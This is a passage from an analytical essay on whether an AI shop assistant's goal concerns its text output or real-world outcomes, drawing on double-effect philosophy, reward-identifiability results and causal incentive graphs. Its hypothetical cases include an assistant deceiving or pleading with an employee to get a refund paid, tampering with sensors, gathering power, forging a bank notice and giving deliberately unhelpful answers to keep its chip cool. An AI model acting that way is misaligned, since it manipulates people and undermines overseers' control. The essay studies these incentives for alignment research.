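One way to answer such excuses is to look more closely at the means. Jonathan Bennett imagined a bomber who wants to terrorise an enemy and needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* replies that something has to produce that appearance, and that the bomber chose killing over holograms. The deaths are therefore a means. This answer doesn't show that the assistant with the reply goal aims to mislead the customer, because misleading the customer isn't how it gets the words written.

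Pruss thinks the answer works against Bennett's bomber, but not against every case. In his counterexample, a rich eccentric offers to save a million people from famine if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper, and you know he is human. But that fact plays no part in your plan, so in the strict sense you intend to kill a mammal and not a man.

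Warren Quinn tried in 1989 to do without closeness. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something so that their involvement will further the agent's purpose. The explorers do, because moving the man is what saves them, and it doesn't matter whether they also intend his death. Quinn called this direct agency, and held that harm done in this way is harder to justify than other harm. His test also distinguishes sensibly between the assistants in the shop. The assistant with the reply goal isn't using the customer, because it would achieve its goal just as well if she weren't there to read the reply. An assistant that deceives the employee to get the refund paid is using the employee.

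In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) found cases that the test gets wrong. Suppose we want to save some valuable books from a bomb, so we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry away the box it is in. The bomb kills her, and this is direct agency. In a second version, we ask her to put the books into a steel case, but she forgets, carries off the bomb instead, and dies in the same way. What we intended for her never happened, so it didn't contribute to her death, and under the test this counts as indirect agency. Her mistake then seems to make our conduct easier to justify, which is hard to believe.

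Pruss proposes judging people by what they *accomplish*. An accomplishment is an actual event that fulfils part of someone's plan, however we describe the event. Killing the first mammal was killing the zookeeper, so you accomplished his death. Pruss adds that an effect is always distinct from its cause, so a pilot who bombs a factory accomplishes the explosion but not the nearby deaths it causes. Combined with the one-event view, this means that the assistant with the reply goal accomplishes the approval, because writing the words was approving the refund, but doesn't accomplish the payment. This result is attractive, and it partly satisfies the objector because the assistant did more than it aimed at. But Pruss distinguishes accomplishing something from intending it.

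None of these proposals has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that a dilemma, possibly the strongest form of the problem, remains unsolved.

We can probably distinguish text goals from world goals without solving the closeness problem. Defenders of double effect need a solution because they use intentions to decide what is permissible, so they can't accept the explorers' excuse. Our question about the assistant is what its goal gives it reason to do, and the explorers' excuse is informative about that kind of question. If the man survived the explosion and crawled away, the explorers would let him go, whereas people who wanted him dead would go after him. Moral disapproval may also explain some of our sense that his death is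 "too close" to be a side effect. Research by Joshua Knobe, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

### Is a refund command too close to the refund?

A workable test is whether the first outcome could occur without the second. If it could, an agent can aim at the first and be indifferent to the second. The string can't occur without its letters or without power for the server, so an assistant that aims at the string has a reason to secure those too. But the string can occur without its effects, so the assistant can aim at the string and be indifferent to them.

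The command goal is the shop's closest equivalent to the dynamite. When everything is connected, `submit_refund()` pays the customer about 97 percent of the time. The next table compares the refund goal with two versions of the command goal, one defined by a fixed list of commands and the other by whatever today's parser accepts. A 1 means the assistant reaches the goal and a 0 means it misses.

| What happens | Fixed list | Today's parser | Refund goal |
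|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the command and everything works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The parser accepts the command, but the bank is down | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An engineer has renamed the function, and the assistant sends the old command | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant sends no command, and an employee pays by hand | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the fixed list, the payment is almost certain to follow, but it isn't part of the aim. The version that depends on today's parser is more like the arm out of the car window, because a rule makes the string count as a command. This version gives the assistant a reason to learn the function's new name or to get the old one restored. But it doesn't cover anything that happens after the parser, and neither version gives the assistant a reason to care whether the bank is working.

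An assistant might also have been trained only on commands that led to payments. That training would not have distinguished aiming at the command from aiming at the payment, and the assistant might have no definite aim at one rather than the other. The first time the bank failed to carry out a command would be informative, because only an assistant that aims at the payment would have a reason to try again. Until then, both kinds of assistant would cost the shop the same amount.

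## Can a goal about the world always be rewritten as a goal about text?

As long as the bank works, nobody can tell an assistant that aims at the refund command from one that aims at the payment. An objector can generalize this by arguing that, for any goal about the world, we can write a table of scores for strings that leads to exactly the same replies. This reverses the original objection, which turned text goals into world goals, but it would also make the distinction empty. It also avoids the point that aims depend on descriptions, because two goals that always lead to the same choices seem to differ only in name.

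### From money back to words

Suppose the shop installs a parser that reads ordinary sentences. When the assistant writes "Refund approved", the parser orders a payment, which reaches the customer 90 percent of the time. When the assistant writes "Please wait", the parser orders nothing, but an employee later pays 20 percent of these customers. Under the assistant's refund goal, the outcome counts as 1 if the money arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

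Write X for whatever happens after the reply, and u(X) for its utility. The assistant picks the reply a with the highest expected utility:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

For "Refund approved" this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. For "Please wait" it is 0.2. Averaging over X leaves one number for each reply, so we can treat these numbers as a new utility function that covers only replies:

u′(a) = E[u(X) | do(a)]

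The reply with the highest u′ is, by definition, the reply with the highest expected u. An assistant that values "Refund approved" at 0.9 and "Please wait" at 0.2, and places no value on money, will therefore choose the same reply as the assistant with the refund goal. u′ qualifies as a text goal because it assigns the same number to any two worlds with the same string. The derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to refunds, so it also works for the copies goal.

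We could also stop the calculation halfway. Having a payment order in the system is worth 0.9 and not having one is worth 0.2, so the refund goal is equivalent to a goal about payment orders. Or we could continue past the string and assign scores to voltage patterns in the server. The result is therefore poor evidence that the assistant "really" aims at words, because it equally supports the claim that the assistant aims at voltages.

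### What the assistant reads, and what it never sees

A real assistant reads something before it replies. Write o for what it reads and h for the hidden variables, the facts it can't observe. The new utility function averages over the hidden variables and keeps the rest:

u′(o, a) = Σ_h P(h | o, do(a)) × u(o, a, h)

In the shop, the hidden variable might be whether the bank is working. If the assistant reads a notice that the bank is closed, its scores change.

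| What the assistant reads | "Refund approved" | "Please wait" |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A complaint, and a notice that the bank is closed | 0 | 0.2 |

The same string now scores 0.9 in one world and 0 in another, so strictly speaking this table isn't a text goal. Although it covers just the assistant's inputs and outputs, it becomes a text goal only when we hold the input fixed.

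*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what it would take for an AI to learn human values, starts from the same kind of model. People can't observe most of what they value, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. Their choices depend only on their estimates of these things, so the choices can't show how much they value anything they can't influence. But people still want the stranger to *be* happy, and estimating that she is happy doesn't satisfy that want.

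The refund goal and the table differ in this way too. Suppose the assistant writes "Refund approved" and the bank then fails. This world scores 0 under the refund goal but still scores 0.9 under the table, even though both lead to the same choice of reply.

The disagreement matters if the assistant gets another turn. The refund goal gives it a reason to try again, but a table that covers only the first reply doesn't. To make the two match again, we have to add rows for later turns, with high scores for retrying the payment and for pleading with the employee. With all those rows added, an assistant following the table would persuade and deceive whenever the refund goal called for it. So writing a goal as a table of inputs and outputs doesn't make it safe. porby's hope for systems that value only their own mapping from inputs to outputs therefore depends on which mapping they value, and in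 particular on whether a person or training process filled in the table from a goal about the world.

### Rewiring the shop

Now an engineer changes the parser. "Refund approved" marks the claim as settled, so it usually goes unpaid, and "Please wait" puts it in a queue for payment. The chance of payment becomes 0.1 for "Refund approved" and 0.8 for "Please wait", and the engineer tells the assistant about the change.

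| Reply | Refund goal, old parser | Refund goal, new parser | Fixed table, either parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund approved" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Please wait" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An assistant with the refund goal switches to "Please wait", but one with the fixed table keeps writing "Refund approved", and nine out of ten customers get nothing. In this *rewiring test*, we change what a system's outputs cause, make sure the system knows, and see whether it changes its outputs.

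The test can distinguish the two goals only if three conditions hold. First, the assistant must know about the new parser, or it will write "Refund approved" with either goal. Second, the change must reverse the order of the replies, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would leave "Refund approved" on top. Third, the table must stay fixed. If someone updates it from E[u(X) | do(a)] whenever the shop changes, it is just the refund goal in another notation, because the updating rule refers to the money.

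*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse on ice looking for cheese. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, these two probabilities swap, and the mouse goes left once it learns of the change.

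Kenton and colleagues also propose a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The test cuts off everything the thing leads to, then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how the thing comes about. In the shop, we could have the bank pay customers at random, whatever the parser orders, and then change which words the parser accepts. An assistant with the refund goal would no longer have any reason to learn the new words, but one that aims at whatever today's parser accepts still would. The result depends on which link we rewire, so we can rewire one link after another to find out how far along the chain a goal reaches.

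A thermostat fails the test because it would keep turning the heater on in cold weather even if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because these systems adapt only if someone retrains them. Even an assistant trained on completed refunds could therefore fail the test now and pass it after a week of retraining. Language models complicate this further because they can also respond to a notice in the prompt without any change to their weights.

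A big enough table can still pass this test, because the engineer's notice is part of the prompt and the table can have a row for it. If that row scores "Please wait" at 0.8, the table matches the refund goal before and after the change. An objector can do this for any list of experiments we think of. The test therefore rules out only tables that somebody wrote in advance without the right rows.

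### How far apart can matching goals be?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the rewriting result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each step a system takes a number that can depend on the situation, the action and what happens next. We can change the rewards for what happens next however we like without changing the system's estimate of how good each action is, as long as the average reward for each action stays the same. They call such a change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as covering any difference between two reward functions that doesn't affect the expected reward.

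For "Refund approved", let x be the reward if the money arrives and y the reward if it doesn't. Under the old parser, a reward function matches the refund goal if

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

The refund goal has x = 1 and y = 0, and the fixed table has x = y = 0.9. But x = 0 and y = 9 also works, which rewards only *failed* payments. If we give "Please wait" a reward of 0 for success and 0.25 for failure, its average reward is the required 0.2. An assistant rewarded only when the customer isn't paid would then write "Refund approved" just as reliably as one rewarded only when she is.

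Under the new parser, "Refund approved" is now worth 0.1 with the refund goal, 0.9 with the fixed table, and 8.1 with the reward for failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment has different probabilities from the old one, then for any expected value you choose, some reward function matches perfectly in the old environment and has that value in the new one. The proof uses a pair of equations like the one above, one for each environment, which always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ. This is a serious problem for anyone who learns a reward function in a simulation and then uses it in the real world.

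Skalse and colleagues point out in an appendix that the ambiguity disappears if rewards may depend only on the situation and the action. Someone who writes every goal as a score for outputs will therefore find a single goal that fits the averages, but only because the notation can't express the others.

The same equations show why rewiring helps. If we knew that the assistant valued "Refund approved" at 0.9 under the old parser and 0.1 under the new one, x would have to be 1 and y would have to be 0. We learn less from the assistant's choices, which show which reply it prefers but not by how much. Still, Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can choose the environments needs only a few to recover a perfectly rational agent's reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. *Identifiability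 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently and the agent chooses with a known kind of randomness.

No behavior can rule out the alternative that an agent gets the same reward whatever happens. Such an agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another, so anything it does is optimal, including everything an assistant with the refund goal would do. Amin and Singh simply exclude this case.

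### What the rock wants

If tables can be as large as we like, we can write one for anything. For example, we can draw a line around a rock, count everything that crosses the line as an action, and assign the rock the goal of doing whatever it does, which it will always achieve.

The general recipe is to let h now stand for everything that has happened so far, and to give the system utility 1 at each step if it does what it would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise. Its actual behaviour then gets the highest possible score. The utility should stay at 0 after the first departure, because otherwise a system that could prolong its life by departing once might collect more points later. A faulty assistant that writes "Please wait" to everybody perfectly maximises this kind of utility, and if it would in fact break down at some step, the utility ranks breaking down highest there too.

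McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They pair any system that has inputs and outputs with an imagined environment that includes a condition for success. They show that some such environment makes the system's behaviour the *only* best behaviour exactly when that behaviour involves no chance. In general, many such environments exist. So if the operator sets the sampler to always pick the likeliest token, there is guaranteed to be a goal for which the assistant's words are the only best output, but we learn nothing about refunds from knowing this. If the sampler involves chance, the guarantee no longer holds, although the behaviour may still tie for best. McGregor and colleagues think their results cast doubt on the idea that one could in principle distinguish agents from everything else by asking whether their behaviour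 is optimal for some task.

This weakens a familiar argument that a capable AI will maximise something out in the world, and will gather money and computers to do it. The argument relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. But the rock also maximises expected utility, so the argument needs a further premise, that the system's preferences are about outcomes. That premise could well be true of a particular system. For instance, training that scores a system on results will tend to remove behaviour that runs in circles. That is a fact about how people build these systems, however, and doesn't follow from the theorem.

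The rewriting result also works in only one direction. Every goal about money has an equivalent table of strings, but few tables have an equivalent goal about money. Suppose p(a) is the chance that reply a gets the customer paid, and the only outcome that counts is whether she is paid. Then

E[u(X) | do(a)] = u(unpaid) + p(a) × [u(paid) − u(unpaid)]

Any goal about payment must therefore rank replies by their chance of payment, from high to low or low to high, or be indifferent between them. Ten replies with different chances of payment can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, and only two of those rankings can come from a goal about payment. If an assistant prefers "Refund approved" to "refund approved", and the parser treats them alike, that preference can't come from a goal about payment.

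This asymmetry is the best reply to the claim that the distinction is empty, and it is why some researchers want to reserve the word "agent" for systems that optimise something far away from themselves. But it requires us to say in advance which outcomes interest us. If X includes the contents of the log, every table is equivalent to a goal about the log, and the asymmetry vanishes.

### The shortest description

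Sometimes behaviour does rule out a type of goal. Suppose the assistant's whole environment is a sign that reads "open" or "closed", and the assistant can flip it or leave it alone. If the assistant flips the sign every time, it can't simply prefer one state of the sign to the other. An assistant that writes "Refund approved" to one customer and "Please wait" to the next can't be following one fixed ranking of strings, provided both replies were available both times. Both arguments assume that the assistant isn't indifferent between its options, because indifference is consistent with any behaviour.

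Such cases are rare. Usually we can explain the same behaviour by a goal about the environment, about what the system observes, about its internal state, or about its actions together with one of these. Suppose an assistant with the refund goal could forge a bank notice saying that the money has arrived, but declines. We can still say that it cares only about seeing such notices if we add that it hates seeing itself forge one. This addition looks contrived, and a natural response is to prefer the explanation that needs the fewest such additions.

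Computer scientists do something similar with finite automata, which are simple machines. Some automata can follow several paths at once, but each has an equivalent that follows only one, so we can't tell from what a machine does whether it follows several. The equivalent can be exponentially larger, with up to 1,024 states in place of 10, so it is reasonable to use the smaller description. In the shop, a table that scores two replies for each of a thousand kinds of conversation has 2,000 scores. The alternative is one sentence, "Choose the reply most likely to get her paid", and a description of how the shop works. That description may be long, but when the engineer changes the parser, we need to correct only one fact in it, whereas much of the table may need new numbers.

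Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this preference into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by its inputs and outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each description is, given the behaviour. They test the method on an object moving around a small grid. Kenton and colleagues object that the method can't separate the two descriptions when a system makes a single choice between two options, because a description of its goal can't be much shorter than the word "left". They add that the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Both objections seem right, and they suggest using the two methods together, with rewiring to produce varied behaviour and simplicity to choose among the remaining explanations.

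Even together, they rely on an assumption about competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions. An assistant that wants customers to go unpaid, but always picks the worst reply for that goal, gives refunds as reliably as one that wants to pay them and always picks the best reply. It also passes every rewiring test. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are trivial, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

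Their results concern agents whose rationality is unknown, which includes people and very likely language models. They conclude that we have to make assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning, and that we can't get these from any amount of observation. The shopkeeper makes such an assumption without noticing. When the assistant switches to "Please wait" and the money arrives, she concludes that it wanted the customer paid. She never considers that it might have been trying to keep the money and failing every time.

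## Can causal distance separate text goals from world goals?

A table of scores for strings can imitate the refund goal, but the strings are right at the assistant's output, while the money is several causal steps away. Causal distance might therefore repair the distinction, if a text goal is about things near the system's output and a world goal is about things far from it. Every output would still have effects, but most would be too far away to count toward a goal about the output itself.

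To use this idea, we need a way to measure the distance.

### How far away do we have to look?

*Locality of goals* (Shimi, 2020) proposes an imaginary ball centred on the system, just large enough to contain everything we need to check to tell whether the system has reached its goal. A smaller ball means a more local goal. The goal that a sensor should read 23 is about as local as a goal can be. Checking that a room stays at 23 °C requires a ball the size of the room, and checking that nobody in the world dies of cancer requires one that contains everybody.

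Shimi wanted the measure because near and far goals seem to go wrong in different ways. A system that aims only at a sensor reading may tamper with the sensor, while one that aims at something out in the world may gather power and resources to get it.

In the shop, the ball gives sensible results at first. We can check the reply goal by reading the assistant's output, but for the refund goal we have to look at a bank account, and for the copies goal we would have to search every printer and screen in the world. The ball can also extend through time. *Locality of goals* describes a series of robots. The first just twitches. The next tries to twitch as much as possible during the next second, another during the next two seconds, and the last for the rest of time.

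A commenter on *Locality of goals* pointed out that a goal's causal distance usually depends on how the world turns out. Keeping a room above 23 degrees is a local goal until someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. Similarly, a customer might bank across the street from the shop, or she might move to New Zealand before her refund arrives. The goal of refunding her is the same in both cases, but the region it covers is far larger in the second.

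We could use the worst case instead. Almost every goal about the environment would then need an unlimited ball, and every goal about the system itself would need a tiny one. The commenter doubted that a number was worth having if its values fell into just two groups. Two groups would suit us, since we want to sort goals into two kinds. But the sorting would depend on whether something is inside or outside the system rather than on distance.

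The causal distance to a goal also depends on who checks whether the goal has been reached, and how sure they have to be. Suppose we can check by inspecting a memory chip 30 centimetres away, but the system itself has to consult one 200 miles away. The commenter argued that 200 miles is the relevant distance, because that is how far the system's influence has to reach. Since nobody can be completely certain that a goal has been reached, the commenter suggested stating the distance for a chosen level of confidence.

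In the shop, when everything is connected, the refund command gets the customer her money about 97 percent of the time. If 95 percent confidence is enough, the assistant can check the refund goal by reading its own output, which oddly makes that goal as local as the reply goal. The assistant needs confirmation from the bank only if it has to be 99 percent confident.

The ball's radius also combines how far away something is with how large it is. Caring about a whole galaxy gets the same score as caring about one vase on the far side of it. Shimi considered letting the ball's centre move and adding the centre's distance from the system to the radius, but the two scores would still be about equal. If the galaxy has diameter D and the system is at one edge, the vase scores D plus almost nothing, and the galaxy scores D/2 + D/2. For the same reason, a refund to one account in New Zealand can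 need as large a ball as a goal about every printer between the system and New Zealand. The size of the region a goal covers seems to need a separate measure.

### Counting the steps

Another approach is to measure distance by the number of intermediate variables between two things in the causal graph, instead of in metres. For example, when someone plans a party for next month, the intermediate variables are the states of the world between now and then. On this measure, moving to New Zealand doesn't make the customer more distant, as long as her refund goes through the same number of banks.

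Unfortunately, the number of steps depends on who draws the graph. The shopkeeper might draw one path from the string to the money and another from the string to the customer's reading of the message:

string → log → parser → payment → money in her account

string → log → chat window → customer reads the message

A website engineer would add a message queue, a web server and a browser between the log and the chat window. A bank clerk would ignore those but add the shop's bank, a clearing house and the customer's bank between the payment and the account.

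| Who draws the graph | Steps from string to reading | Steps from string to money |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 3 | 4 |
| Web engineer | 6 | 4 |
| Bank clerk | 3 | 7 |

All three graphs can be correct, because a causal graph can leave out intermediate variables without becoming false. But the money is further away than the reading in some of them and not in others.

The same problem affects the text, since each token depends on all the earlier ones. If a graph has a variable for every token in a 500-token reply, the longest path from the first token to the last has 499 steps, and the shortest has one. By the longest path, the last token is more than a hundred times further from the first than the money is from the string in the shopkeeper's graph.

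However many variables we insert between the string and the payment, the payment still comes after the string on any single path. So causal steps can give an order along a path, but they can't give a number that separates text from the world.

### Losing bits on the way to the bank

A better measure might be how much of the system's influence survives the journey. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and tilting the box confines it to four of them. This halves the possibilities twice, so it counts as two bits of optimisation. More generally, let P(x) be the probability of outcome x with the system in place, and let Q(x) be its probability with some reference system, such as one that acts at random. Then

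bits = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose the shop assistant has eight possible replies. One is the refund command, and the other seven never lead to a payment. The reference system picks one of the eight at random, while the real assistant always sends the command. As before, the parser accepts 99 percent of commands and the payment service completes 98 percent of refunds.

| Stage | Chance with the assistant | Chance with random replies | Bits |
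|---|---|---|---|
| The refund command goes out | 100% | 12.5% | 3.00 |
| The parser accepts it | 99% | 12.4% | 2.91 |
| The money arrives | 97% | 12.1% | 2.77 |

These numbers can never rise along the chain. The machinery between two consecutive stages works the same way whichever system wrote the reply, so the two stages together contain no more bits than the earlier one alone. The later stage can't contain more bits than the two together, so it can't contain more than the earlier one.

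This measure solves the problem of the three drawings, because adding a clearing house to the graph doesn't change the bits at the customer's account. But it doesn't track distance very well. If the parser and the payment service never failed, the money would get all 3 bits and so be no further away than the command. The result also depends on the reference. Compared with a system that already sends the command half the time, the assistant adds only 1 bit at the first stage.

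A small number of bits doesn't imply small consequences, either. Someone who sends a few lines of code to a server might start a superintelligence that transforms the world, and a few lines of code contain relatively few bits. (They would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence does.)

The biggest problem is that bits measure what a system brings about, regardless of its goal. An assistant with the refund goal sends the refund command every time, and so does one whose goal is to emit a command from a fixed list containing only that command. The table is therefore the same for both.

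The idea that distant goals are different is still partly right, because distant things usually depend on only a few features of what a system does. Another commenter on *Locality of goals* connected this with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means. If a goal concerns only distant things, the system has a reason to control only the summary information that reaches them. The bank receives either an order or no order, with no information about the assistant's capital letters. But the parser discards the capitals within two steps of the string, whereas a good archive could preserve them for a hundred years, so the number of steps isn't what matters here.

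### A slow reply and a hot chip

Some text goals are causally distant from the assistant's choice, and some world goals are very close to it. Suppose the shop prepares a time capsule for which the assistant chooses a message, and the runtime stores the message for a century before emitting it on a screen. If the assistant's goal is for the emitted string to be "Refund approved", this is a text goal by the rule used so far, because it depends only on which string comes out. But nobody can check for a hundred years whether the goal is met. The goal also gives the assistant a reason to care about the archive, since the storage could decay or a curator could edit the message.

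Suppose that the assistant's goal is to keep its own chip below 70 °C. We can check this within a few centimetres of the processor, but it is a world goal, because the assistant can output the same string whether the chip is cool or hot. The goal might also lead the assistant to act on things much further away, such as by asking a technician to turn up the air conditioning or giving unhelpful answers so that customers leave sooner.

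To know what a goal gives a system reason to influence, we therefore need to know how the system's choice can affect whether the goal is met. The place we have to look to check the goal is a poor guide to this.

### What lies between the choice and the goal?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal graphs with two special kinds of variable, a decision D that the system chooses and a utility U that it tries to maximize. They say the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision can affect its utility through X.

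Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy can affect the system's utility, there is an incentive on X. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every best way of choosing, some alternative decision d gives

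E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here, o is what the system has observed. U(X_d) is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the system's actual decision.

For example, the assistant with the refund goal sends the refund command and has an expected utility of 0.97. Let d be the reply "We cannot help", which would have produced no payment order. If we delete the order but leave everything else as the command made it, the expected utility falls to 0, so there is an incentive on the order. If we instead keep the order but give the customer the mood she would have been in after reading "We cannot help", the money arrives as often as before. The expected utility stays at 0.97, so there is no incentive on her mood. With the reply goal, the assistant writes "Refund approved" and gets a utility of 1, which neither change affects.

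We can often skip the arithmetic by looking at the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a path of arrows from D to U that passes through X. Without a path from D to X, changing the decision can't change X, and without a path from X to U, changing X can't change the utility. If there is a path from D to U through X, we can always choose numbers that produce an incentive, for instance by making every variable on the path copy the one before it.

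With the shopkeeper's graph, the results are as follows.

| Goal | Log | Parser accepts | Payment | Customer's mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply goal | No | No | No | No |
| Command goal, fixed list | No | No | No | No |
| Command goal, today's parser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The number of steps no longer matters, and neither does where the customer lives. Including the web engineer and the bank clerk would add columns to this table without changing any of the answers already in it.

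The path criterion also explains the time capsule and hot chip cases. The archive lies on the path from the assistant's choice to the emitted string, and the technician lies on the path from the choice to the temperature, so both goals can give the assistant an incentive to influence things outside itself. The goal of having as many of the assistant's replies as possible contain "Refund approved" can do the same, because the path to later replies runs through customers who come back.

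The ordinary reply goal is different because the runtime emits the reply immediately. The assistant can still have an incentive to influence the sampler and the power supply, but nothing that happens after the emission can affect it. The reply goal therefore gives the assistant no reason to influence the employee who later reads the log.

Adding tools makes the difference clearer. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition that covered anything a system would benefit from controlling. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. The new definition also requires a causal path from the system's decision to the thing it would benefit from controlling. As long as the assistant's reply can't affect whether the bank's computers are running,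 the refund goal gives it no instrumental control incentive on them. If an engineer lets the assistant email the bank, that creates a new path, and the refund goal may give the assistant a reason to use it. An email sent after the reply can't help with the reply goal.

### Effects that are off the path

An assistant can still have a large effect on something without having an incentive to control it. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) introduces a second concept, the *impact incentive*, which exists on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable away from where some baseline behaviour would have left it. A graph can allow an impact incentive only if arrows lead from the decision to both the variable and the utility, but the variable doesn't have to affect the utility.

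The reply goal can therefore create an impact incentive on the customer's mood, compared with an assistant that stays silent, because every reply that achieves the goal tells her that the shop has approved her refund. The original objection's claim about effects is true and concerns impact, while its claim about reasons is false and concerns control.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find that the same path criterion applies to intention. Roughly, they hold that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to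 get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

The path criterion is also useful for design. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts it recommends can change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to make users' opinions more predictable. They suggest removing the path through changed opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences.

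The shop could do the same for the employee who pays 30 percent of written promises, or 60 percent if the assistant also pleads with him. If the shop scores every promise by how an employee who hadn't read the plea would respond, the reply gets 0.30 with or without the plea, so the assistant gains nothing by pleading. The assistant might still plead out of habit, and Carey notes that removing the incentive doesn't stop a variable from changing as a side effect.

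### Whose graph?

The path criterion gives only a yes or a no, and a yes means only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. In the refund assistant's case, it gives the same answer for the payment order as for much weaker influences. For instance, the server's heat might very slightly affect the weather and so the chance of a power cut at the bank. In a complete physical graph, the refund goal might have paths through almost everything that happens before the money arrives.

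To separate these cases, we need to know how much utility depends on each variable. When the parser works, all 0.97 of the expected utility depends on the payment order, and almost none depends on the weather. Distance is again a matter of degree, but we now measure it by how much of the goal depends on a path rather than by the number of steps in the path.

To apply the criterion, we also need the right graph, and we can't always infer it from a system's behavior. Suppose one assistant gets a point for writing "Refund approved" and another point if the words appear in the log. A second assistant gets two points for writing the words. If the log never fails, their scores always match, but only the first assistant's graph has a path through the log. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of graphs with this structure to show that two graphs can predict all the same outcomes but imply different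 incentives. We would have to interfere with the log to tell the two assistants apart.

Ward and colleagues tried something like this on GPT-4. They added a sentence guaranteeing a particular outcome to a prompt and checked whether the answer changed. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the researchers' definition, GPT-4 had therefore intended to get an ambulance sent.

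But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A likely explanation is that the added sentence made the request sound more dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. In a conversation, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without also telling the model something else.

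Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the arrows because they built the system. The shopkeeper's engineers know how the parser is connected to the bank, but they may not know where to put U, because training doesn't label the variable that a model is trying to increase.

Even when we know exactly how a system works, we may be able to draw more than one causal graph of it. Carey describes a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as the agent, its utility is the reward, and the path from action to utility runs through the future state of the environment. If we treat only the part that picks actions as the agent, its utility is the estimate. The path then goes directly from the action to the estimate, and the future state becomes a side effect. The physical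 process is the same in both graphs, and its influence on the environment may be just as carefully tuned to the reward.

The table of scores that imitates the refund goal works in the same way. Its path from string to score doesn't involve the bank, but if we count whoever or whatever filled in the table as part of the agent, the path includes the payment.

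## Can the boundary between a system and its environment separate them?

Whether the bank lies on the path from the assistant's choice to its goal depends on what we count as the assistant. This suggests a second repair, which is to draw a *boundary* around the system that observations cross coming in and actions cross going out. A text goal then concerns what the system outputs at the boundary, and a world goal concerns what lies beyond it. The distance to the customer's bank no longer matters, because a bank across the street and a bank in New Zealand are both outside the boundary.

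### Four things a goal can be about

Once we have drawn the boundary between an agent and its environment, a goal can concern states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, its actions, or a mix of these.

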